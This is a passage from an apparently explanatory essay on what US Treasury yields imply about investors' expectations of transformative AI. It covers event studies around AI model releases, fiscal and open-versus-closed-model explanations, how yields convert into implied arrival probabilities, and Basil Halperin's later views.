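If the releases disappointed investors, technology shares should also have fallen, but Andrews and Farboodi find no clear change in the share price of Nvidia, which makes chips for several of the laboratories, or in the S&P 500 index of large US companies.

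### Caution and saving

Another possibility is that news about AI makes people save more as a precaution. In the forward-rate formula, more uncertainty about growth would lower the rate further as m increases. The estimated slope of 0.0003 is practically zero and has the wrong sign, so Andrews and Farboodi conclude that uncertainty about growth plays little role.

Their test can't rule out fear of job loss as an explanation. Suppose a new model convinces workers that they face a higher risk of a pay cut every year from now on. In the earlier formula r = ρ + ηg − κ, this raises κ by the same amount in every year and lowers all forward rates equally. Lower expected growth would change the forward curve in exactly the same way. So would a higher yearly risk of a disaster that most people survive.

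Yields could also fall while investors expect more growth if the gains from AI are unequal. In Caleb Maresca's 2026 model, the people who price safe bonds may lose out even as the whole economy gains. In Ricardo Caballero's 2026 model, as Andrews and Farboodi describe it, AI makes wealthy households richer, and they save much of the gain, which pushes interest rates down. If Caballero's mechanism were at work around model releases, share prices should have risen too, unless most of the gains went to owners of unlisted companies. The S&P 500 did not clearly rise, which is weak evidence against his explanation.

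### Safer government debt

Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, argue that yields can fall because investors expect *more* growth. The US government repays its debt out of future taxes, and faster growth raises tax revenue much more than it raises spending. They cite Congressional Budget Office estimates that if productivity growth were 0.1 percentage points lower for a decade, the government would lose $572 billion in revenue but save only $43 billion in mandatory spending, such as pensions and health care.

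Using the same estimates in reverse, Kung and colleagues calculate that 0.1 percentage points of extra growth would raise the value of the taxes and other income backing the debt by $1.3 trillion, about 4% of the debt's market value. If bond prices reflected the whole gain, yields on ordinary Treasuries would be about 70 basis points lower. With half a percentage point of extra growth, the debt would be about 124% of GDP in 2055 instead of 172%.

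Kung and colleagues report that the ten-year yield fell by 6.6 basis points in a three-day window around 17 AI model releases, and by 9.0 over fifteen days. They estimate that only about 0.013 percentage points of extra yearly growth would produce the larger fall. Their calculation includes the effect that consumption smoothing predicts, with real interest rates rising about one for one with growth in the long run, but the improvement in public finances outweighs it. Such a small rise in expected growth is a much more believable explanation than a collapse in growth expectations.

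But their estimate is rough. The post gives the effect of 0.1 points of growth as 70 basis points in one place and 101 in another. It also gives two figures, 1.07% and 1.53%, for how much tax revenue grows when GDP grows by 1%. Congress might also spend the extra revenue or cut taxes, as it did in 2001 and 2003 after the surpluses of the late 1990s.

Better public finances can lower yields only if investors currently see some risk in government debt. Lustig (2026), in *America's Risky Debt*, argues that they do, because they now pay a smaller premium for the safety of Treasuries. But the payments on a Treasury bond are fixed, so once investors consider the debt safe, even faster growth can't make it much safer or lower yields much further in this way. The fiscal explanation could therefore be right about modest growth while explosive growth would still raise yields.

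The evidence that AI news made the US government less likely to default is mixed. If it did, insurance against a US default should have become cheaper, and the gap between corporate and Treasury yields should have widened. Andrews and Farboodi find no lasting change in the price of five-year default insurance around releases. The yield gap did not widen around good-news releases, though it did around the others. These tests are not decisive, since AI news may also change the risk of lending to companies, which affects the yield gap. Investors may also worry more that the government will let inflation erode its debts than that it will default, and default insurance doesn't cover losses from inflation.

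### Open and closed models

Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, repeated the exercise but included open models, which anyone can download and run. His sample contains 23 open models, such as Meta's Llama, and 24 closed ones, which companies keep on their own computers, all released between November 2022 and August 2025. The table shows his estimates of how ordinary Treasury yields changed, relative to their trend, from 15 trading days before a release to 15 after it.

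| Maturity | Around closed releases (basis points) | Around open releases (basis points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | −9.8 | −4.5 |
| 5 years | −19.8 | +11.6 |
| 10 years | −19.5 | +12.8 |
| 20 years | −17.7 | +12.3 |
| 30 years | −17.6 | +12.8 |

When Björkegren combines all the releases, the effect is close to zero, which would resolve the puzzle of implausibly large total changes in beliefs. But it is unclear why investors would react in opposite directions to open and closed models, since the two use similar technology and Metaculus forecasts changed in similar ways around both.

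He suggests that open models may lead many more firms to invest in AI, which would increase the demand for loans. AI companies now borrow enough for bond investors to take notice. *How AI Debt Financing Impacts Duration Supply and Interest Rates* (De Vere, Ramaswamy and Searls, 2026) describes how long-term borrowing for data centres affects US interest rates. Kitco's *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market* (2026) attributes part of that year's rise in Treasury yields to the wave of new bonds. MSCI is more doubtful in *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026), because the gap between many AI companies' bond yields and Treasury yields has widened, so these bonds compete less directly with Treasuries. Large companies do most of this borrowing, though, so it doesn't explain why yields would rise only around open releases.

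The rises in yields after open releases are weaker evidence than the falls after closed ones. In some of Björkegren's checks, yields around open releases can't be distinguished from their trend, though the difference between open and closed releases usually remains significant. The list of open models also includes minor updates, such as Google's Gemma 1.1, that few bond investors are likely to have noticed. Real yields moved less than nominal yields, with the 30-year TIPS yield falling by 7 to 10 basis points after closed releases and rising by 7 to 9 after open ones, so inflation expectations account for a good part of the changes in the table.

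The other study finds that yields fall more when a release moves the Metaculus date forward, but Björkegren finds no meaningful difference between releases that moved the date forward and those that moved it back. Among closed models alone, he also finds that yields seem to fall more when the date moves forward, but his estimate is extremely imprecise.

### Leaks, overlaps and other news

Much of the fall in yields happens before the release. Björkegren estimates that the ten-year yield eventually falls by 19.5 basis points around the release of a closed model, and that 12.5 of those come by the day before. Andrews and Farboodi find that yields start to fall 10 to 15 trading days before a release. It is hard to see how the few outsiders who test models early could move the market for US government debt that far ahead. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had access to GPT-4.5 a week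 before the public did, for example.

Narrower windows exclude more unrelated news but give less clear results. In the 2025 version, Andrews and Farboodi found no significant change with a window of five days on either side. Christensen and Rudebusch, who studied the natural rate, also found falls in three-day windows. Those falls added up to at most 0.35 percentage points over all releases, whereas a fall of ten basis points around each of 30 releases would add up to three percentage points.

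There are also fewer independent events than release dates, because the 61-day windows overlap. The average trading day in 2025 falls inside nearly four of them. In November 2025, OpenAI, xAI and Google all released models within a week, so their windows cover almost all the same news.

Some release dates coincide with large moves in yields that had other causes. OpenAI released GPT-4 four days after the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023, when investors were rushing into Treasuries. Three more releases came in November and early December 2023, while the ten-year yield was falling by more than a percentage point as investors came to expect lower policy rates. Andrews and Farboodi get similar estimates when they drop any single date. When they drop any three, yields still fall around good-news releases, but for some combinations the fall is no longer statistically significant. At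 longer maturities, the fall also remains when they control for economic surprises, market volatility and the tone of the news. No single release therefore explains the result, but a few coincidences could have made it look stronger than it is.

### Evidence that could separate the explanations

Foreign bonds would help show why AI news lowers yields. If it does so by improving public finances, yields should fall most in heavily indebted countries and hardly at all in Switzerland or Denmark, where public debt is low. If instead investors expect lower growth worldwide, or people everywhere fear for their wages, Swiss and Danish yields should fall too.

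Surveys could help to distinguish fear of job loss from lower hopes for economic growth. In household surveys, workers who expect AI to take their jobs should plan to save more after an impressive release, especially in the occupations most exposed to AI. If investors have instead become less hopeful about the economy as a whole, professional forecasters should lower their long-run growth forecasts.

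AI labs have also released many models since December 2025. Economists can test the pattern on these releases with the same windows and the same Metaculus question, so they would not be choosing the method after seeing the results. If yields do not fall around the new good-news releases, the original pattern was probably a coincidence.

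## What current rates imply about the arrival date

The event studies do not settle whether news about AI raises or lowers yields. If we assume, as Chow and colleagues do, that expecting TAI raises them, we can use their model to infer the probability of TAI from a given yield.

### From a yield to a probability

In the simple model, the prospect of TAI raises a long yield by roughly the average yearly arrival probability. Let x be the part of the 30-year real yield that comes from TAI, written as a decimal. The chance of TAI within 30 years that investors have in mind is then about

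P = 1 − exp(−30x)

An increase of half a percentage point in the yield (x = 0.005) implies a 14% chance of TAI before the bond matures. One point implies 26%, two points 45% and three points 59%. The formula slightly understates the chance, because a bond keeps some value if a boom comes shortly before it matures. For example, the 2023 forecast puts the chance of TAI at 63%, but its arrival probabilities add about three points to the yield, for which the formula gives 59%.

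Finding x is the hard part, because nobody can observe what the yield would be without TAI. On 4 August 2026, the 30-year US real yield was 2.96%, or about 3.1% for a bond with a single payment. The table splits that 3.1% in different ways.

| Assumed rate without TAI | Reason for choosing it | Points due to TAI | Implied chance of TAI within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1% | Growth and impatience explain the whole yield | 0 | 0% |
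| 2.8% | The 2023 calibration | 0.3 | 9% |
| 2.1% | TAI explains a one-point rise since 2020 | 1.0 | 26% |
| 1.6% | The yield at the end of 2022, if investors saw no chance of TAI then | 1.5 | 36% |
| 0.8% | The average return on safe US debt, 1889–1978 | 2.3 | 50% |

All five rows use the same market price, and none of the assumptions is absurd. A one-percentage-point error in the assumed rate without TAI is enough to hide about a one-in-four chance of TAI.

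Uncertainty of that size is normal. Besides the market-based estimates of the natural rate discussed earlier, Christensen and Rudebusch report that professional forecasters' projections of the long-run real rate have risen by about one point since 2020. Nearly all of the long pre-pandemic decline in interest rates happened in three-day windows around Federal Reserve meetings, but none of the recent rise did. Ageing and other slow changes still seem to be pushing rates down, which makes the rise even harder to explain. TAI could account for anywhere from none to all of the unexplained one-point rise.

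The rate without TAI could also be higher than the market yield. If η is 1.5 instead of 1, the Ramsey rule gives a rate of 3.7%, and the formula gives a chance of −20%. A chance can't be negative, so we can conclude only that some assumption is wrong.

Investment in AI may be raising interest rates even if investors don't expect TAI. In the Mercatus Center interview, Halperin says that borrowing to build data centres is probably pushing up rates already, and mentions a bond of about $27 billion issued by Meta. A company may borrow on that scale because it expects good profits from ordinary AI products. Someone who attributed the resulting rise in yields to expectations of TAI would overestimate the chance of it.

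Chow and colleagues do not convert yields into probabilities. In their original post, they write that it is not possible to work out exact numbers for the forecast implicit in market prices.

### What a low rate can rule out

A given chance of TAI before maturity adds more to the yield of a shorter bond, because the expected loss is spread over fewer years. This table shows how many percentage points various chances would add to yields if TAI immediately made bonds worthless.

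| Maturity | 10% chance | 25% chance | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1.1 | 2.9 | 6.9 |
| 20 years | 0.5 | 1.4 | 3.5 |
| 30 years | 0.4 | 1.0 | 2.3 |
| 50 years | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.4 |

For the ten-year bond these numbers are too high, because a few years of 30% growth don't make its payment worthless. In the 2023 model, a 50% chance of TAI within ten years adds about five percentage points to the ten-year yield. That yield was 2.40% in August 2026, so if investors had held that forecast, the yield without TAI would have been about −2.6%. The same forecast adds 6.5 points to the 30-year yield if the yearly probability stays the same after the first decade, which implies a 30-year yield of −3.4% without TAI. Rates that low are very hard to believe in peacetime, with inflation under control. If the model is even roughly right, bond investors as a group put the chance of TAI within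 ten years below 50%.

Current rates are much weaker evidence about smaller chances of TAI. A 20% chance of TAI by 2043 adds 1.1 percentage points to the 30-year yield, and a 10% chance adds 0.5. The yield rose by two points in 2022 alone, for reasons that probably had little to do with AI.

Chow and colleagues wrote that markets were "decisively rejecting" TAI within ten years. They also made the weaker claim that markets did not expect a high probability of it over 30 to 50 years. If "high" means at least 50%, markets could have expected this over the next 30 years at the end of 2022 only if the rate without TAI was about −0.7%. That was low, but the actual yield had been −0.4% at the start of that year. By August 2026, the required rate had risen to 0.8%, equal to the long-run average return on safe debt. Current yields therefore don't rule out an even chance of TAI within 30 years.

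An even chance of TAI within 50 years would add only 1.4 percentage points to a 50-year bond's yield. The British bond that sold at a yield of −2.4% in 2021 seems to rule out even that increase, but demand from pension funds distorted its price. Chow and colleagues also mention a 100-year Austrian bond that yielded less than 3% before inflation. An even chance of TAI within a century would add just 0.7 points to such a bond's yield, so the Austrian yield is weak evidence too.

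### Distant TAI, a wrong model or inattentive investors

In 1970 the economist Eugene Fama described what economists now call the joint-hypothesis problem. To check whether a market price is correct, we need a model of the correct price. If the market price differs from the model's price, the market or the model may be wrong.

A low real rate may mean that investors expect TAI late or never. It may also mean that they expect it soon, but that this expectation doesn't raise interest rates. In the abstract on Marginal Revolution, Maresca draws this lesson from his 2026 model and advises caution in reading market expectations from long-term yields. Or investors may not have considered the question. In their 2023 draft, Chow and colleagues allow for this by saying that real rates can forecast TAI "to the extent that" financial markets are efficient at gathering information.

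Surveys measure beliefs more directly than interest rates do. In the Future of Life Institute's *What Markets Tell Us About AI Timelines (with Basil Halperin)*, a podcast interview published in September 2025, Halperin says that the average ten-year growth forecast of banks and consultancies had barely changed. If investors expected explosive growth and the model were wrong about its effect on rates, those forecasts should still have risen. The survey evidence therefore makes it less likely that investors widely expect aligned TAI and that rates fail to reflect this because the model is wrong. It doesn't show whether forecasters have rejected TAI or never thought about it, and growth forecasts don't normally account for the possibility of human extinction.

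Some large bond investors have now studied AI and interest rates, but not all accept the consumption-smoothing argument. PIMCO, for example, thinks precautionary saving and greater optimism about public finances could support bond prices over the medium term. A fund manager who believes this would buy bonds on good news about AI. Yields could then stay low even though investors are paying close attention to AI.

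### The case for trusting bond prices

Chow and colleagues trust markets because anyone who knows a price is wrong can profit by trading on it. They estimate that at least $1 trillion is at stake in US Treasuries alone if investors are badly wrong about TAI. The estimate uses duration, which is roughly the percentage by which a bond's price falls when its yield rises by one percentage point.

1. The average duration of privately held Treasuries was about 4, so a three-point rise in yields would reduce their value by about 12%.
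2. Private investors held about $17 trillion of them, and 12% of that is $2.04 trillion.
3. Bonds with more than ten years to maturity accounted for 55% of this sensitivity. If only their yields rose, the loss would be about $1.1 trillion, which Chow and colleagues round down to $1 trillion.

The true figure is probably somewhat lower. If all the long bonds behaved like the 20-year bond in the earlier example, which lost 44% of its value instead of 60%, the total would be about $0.8 trillion. No single trader could collect that much, since large sales would move the price long before then. But even a small fraction would pay for a lot of AI research.

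Chow and colleagues also give examples of markets that were surprisingly well informed. After the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, investors seem to have identified the responsible supplier before any official finding. When the US announced hydrogen bomb tests in 1954, shares in lithium producers rose by 461%. Armen Alchian, an economist at the defence research institute RAND, inferred from this that the bomb contained lithium, and his superiors suppressed his paper. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Halperin adds that shares in companies that stood to gain from coups planned by the CIA rose before the coups took place.

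In these examples, somebody already knew the answer and traders could expect to profit within months, whereas nobody knows when TAI will arrive and a bet on it may take decades to pay off. Halperin accepts that markets are less reliable over long periods. He notes that four years before a US presidential election, betting markets often overstate the chances of hopeless candidates, because few people want to tie up money for that long to correct the odds. In their original post, he and his co-authors list tests of how well markets forecast distant events as future work.

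Critics replied that hardly anyone in finance was looking at the question. One said that in early 2023 analysts and consultants almost never discussed artificial general intelligence, and that those who mentioned it usually said they would leave it out of their forecasts. He estimated that investors who expected it by the 2030s controlled less than $1 trillion, too little to outweigh everyone who would trade against them. He cited betting on the 2020 US election as a precedent, where well-informed people made money because there weren't enough of them to correct the odds. The authors answered that government bond markets are vastly larger than betting markets and don't limit traders to small positions.

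That answer does not fully address the objection, because a bigger market gives informed traders more to gain but also means they need more money to move prices. Halperin says that prices reflect the beliefs of the marginal trader, who is likely to be better informed than the average person. But when the hosts press him on this in another podcast interview (*Basil Halperin*, Justified Posteriors), he says that prices are something like an average of beliefs weighted by wealth and risk tolerance. With a weighted average, a small group of experts can be right without affecting yields much.

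More investors have considered TAI since 2023. Halperin's debates with Leopold Aschenbrenner inspired the original post, and Aschenbrenner later founded an investment fund based on the expectation of rapid AI progress. Halperin reports that Aschenbrenner expects interest rates to rise once bond traders "wake up", and that the fund had about $1.5 billion in 2025, which is less than 0.01% of the $17 trillion in Treasuries. The critics' point has lost some force because banks now publish research on AI, though most of it is about data centres and modest changes in growth.

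### How much a low rate should change a forecast

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance of TAI within ten years and then learns that real rates are low. How far she should lower her estimate depends on c, the probability she assigns to the market having priced TAI correctly.

To keep the example simple, suppose that a market that prices TAI correctly has high rates if TAI is coming within ten years and low rates if it isn't. Otherwise, rates are low in both cases. By Bayes' rule, her new estimate is

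0.5(1 − c) / [0.5(1 − c) + 0.5] = (1 − c) / (2 − c)

Correct pricing in this sense requires investors to know the future. The last column of the table instead assumes that investors who study TAI carefully reach the wrong conclusion one time in five, whether or not TAI is coming.

| Probability that the market has priced TAI correctly (c) | New estimate if careful investors are always right | New estimate if they are right 80% of the time |
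|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9% | 25% |
| 50% | 33% | 40% |
| 10% | 47% | 48% |

Low rates should greatly lower the estimated chance of TAI for a reader who trusts the market almost completely, but hardly change it for one who thinks investors have ignored TAI. They should also affect how much a reader trusts the market. If she began with a c of 50%, thought TAI quite likely and assumed that careful investors are always right, the low rate should reduce her c to 33%, because a well-informed market would probably have had high rates.

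It is easy to set c too high, because three things must all be true: investors have studied TAI, they have been able to act on their conclusions, and expecting TAI actually raises rates. If each has an independent 80% chance of being true, c is only 51%.

One critic of the original post argued that people who already knew how few wealthy and influential investors expected AGI soon should not update at all on the low rate, since they would learn nothing new from it. Chow and colleagues disagreed strongly, because in their view prices reflect what the best-informed traders know rather than what most people believe. The critic is right about a reader who already took investors' opinions into account when she arrived at her 50%, because she would count the same evidence twice if she also updated on the low rate.

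### What Halperin has said since 2025

In several interviews since 2025, Halperin has used the argument mainly against short timelines. He told the Future of Life Institute that low rates made him substantially more confident that *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI surpasses humans within a few years, would not come true. In March 2026 he told the Mercatus Center that markets did not expect explosive growth in the next five or ten years, "maybe even the next 20", which is a more modest claim than the original post's 30 to 50 years. He also called the argument a "simple gut check" and said that even growth of 5% a year, which would be astounding, would be hard to detect in interest rates.

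He also thinks looking at markets was most useful before ChatGPT, when few people were forecasting AI progress. But if so few people had studied the question, investors probably hadn't either, so bond prices could not have contained much information about it.

His own forecast is much more bullish than the one he infers from the market. In the Justified Posteriors interview, he gives a 10–15% chance that things get "really crazy" before 2030 and a 50–80% chance that TAI arrives between 2035 and 2050. If every investor held beliefs in the middle of those ranges, the 30-year yield would be more than four percentage points higher under the simple model. He bases the forecast mainly on other evidence, such as METR's measurements of how long a task AI systems can complete. He arrives at the late 2040s by assuming that this length doubles every seven months until spending on computers slows around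 2030, and by allowing for harder tasks and higher reliability. Seven months now looks too long, since the doubling time since 2024 is 89 days in METR's January 2026 figures.

When the hosts asked how much higher interest rates would change his forecast, he declined to give a number but said he would be "pretty surprised and interested" if real rates rose by another percentage point. At the time, he put the ten-year real yield at 1.8% and the 30-year yield at 2.6%. By August 2026, the ten-year yield had risen by about 0.6 points and the 30-year yield by about 0.4.
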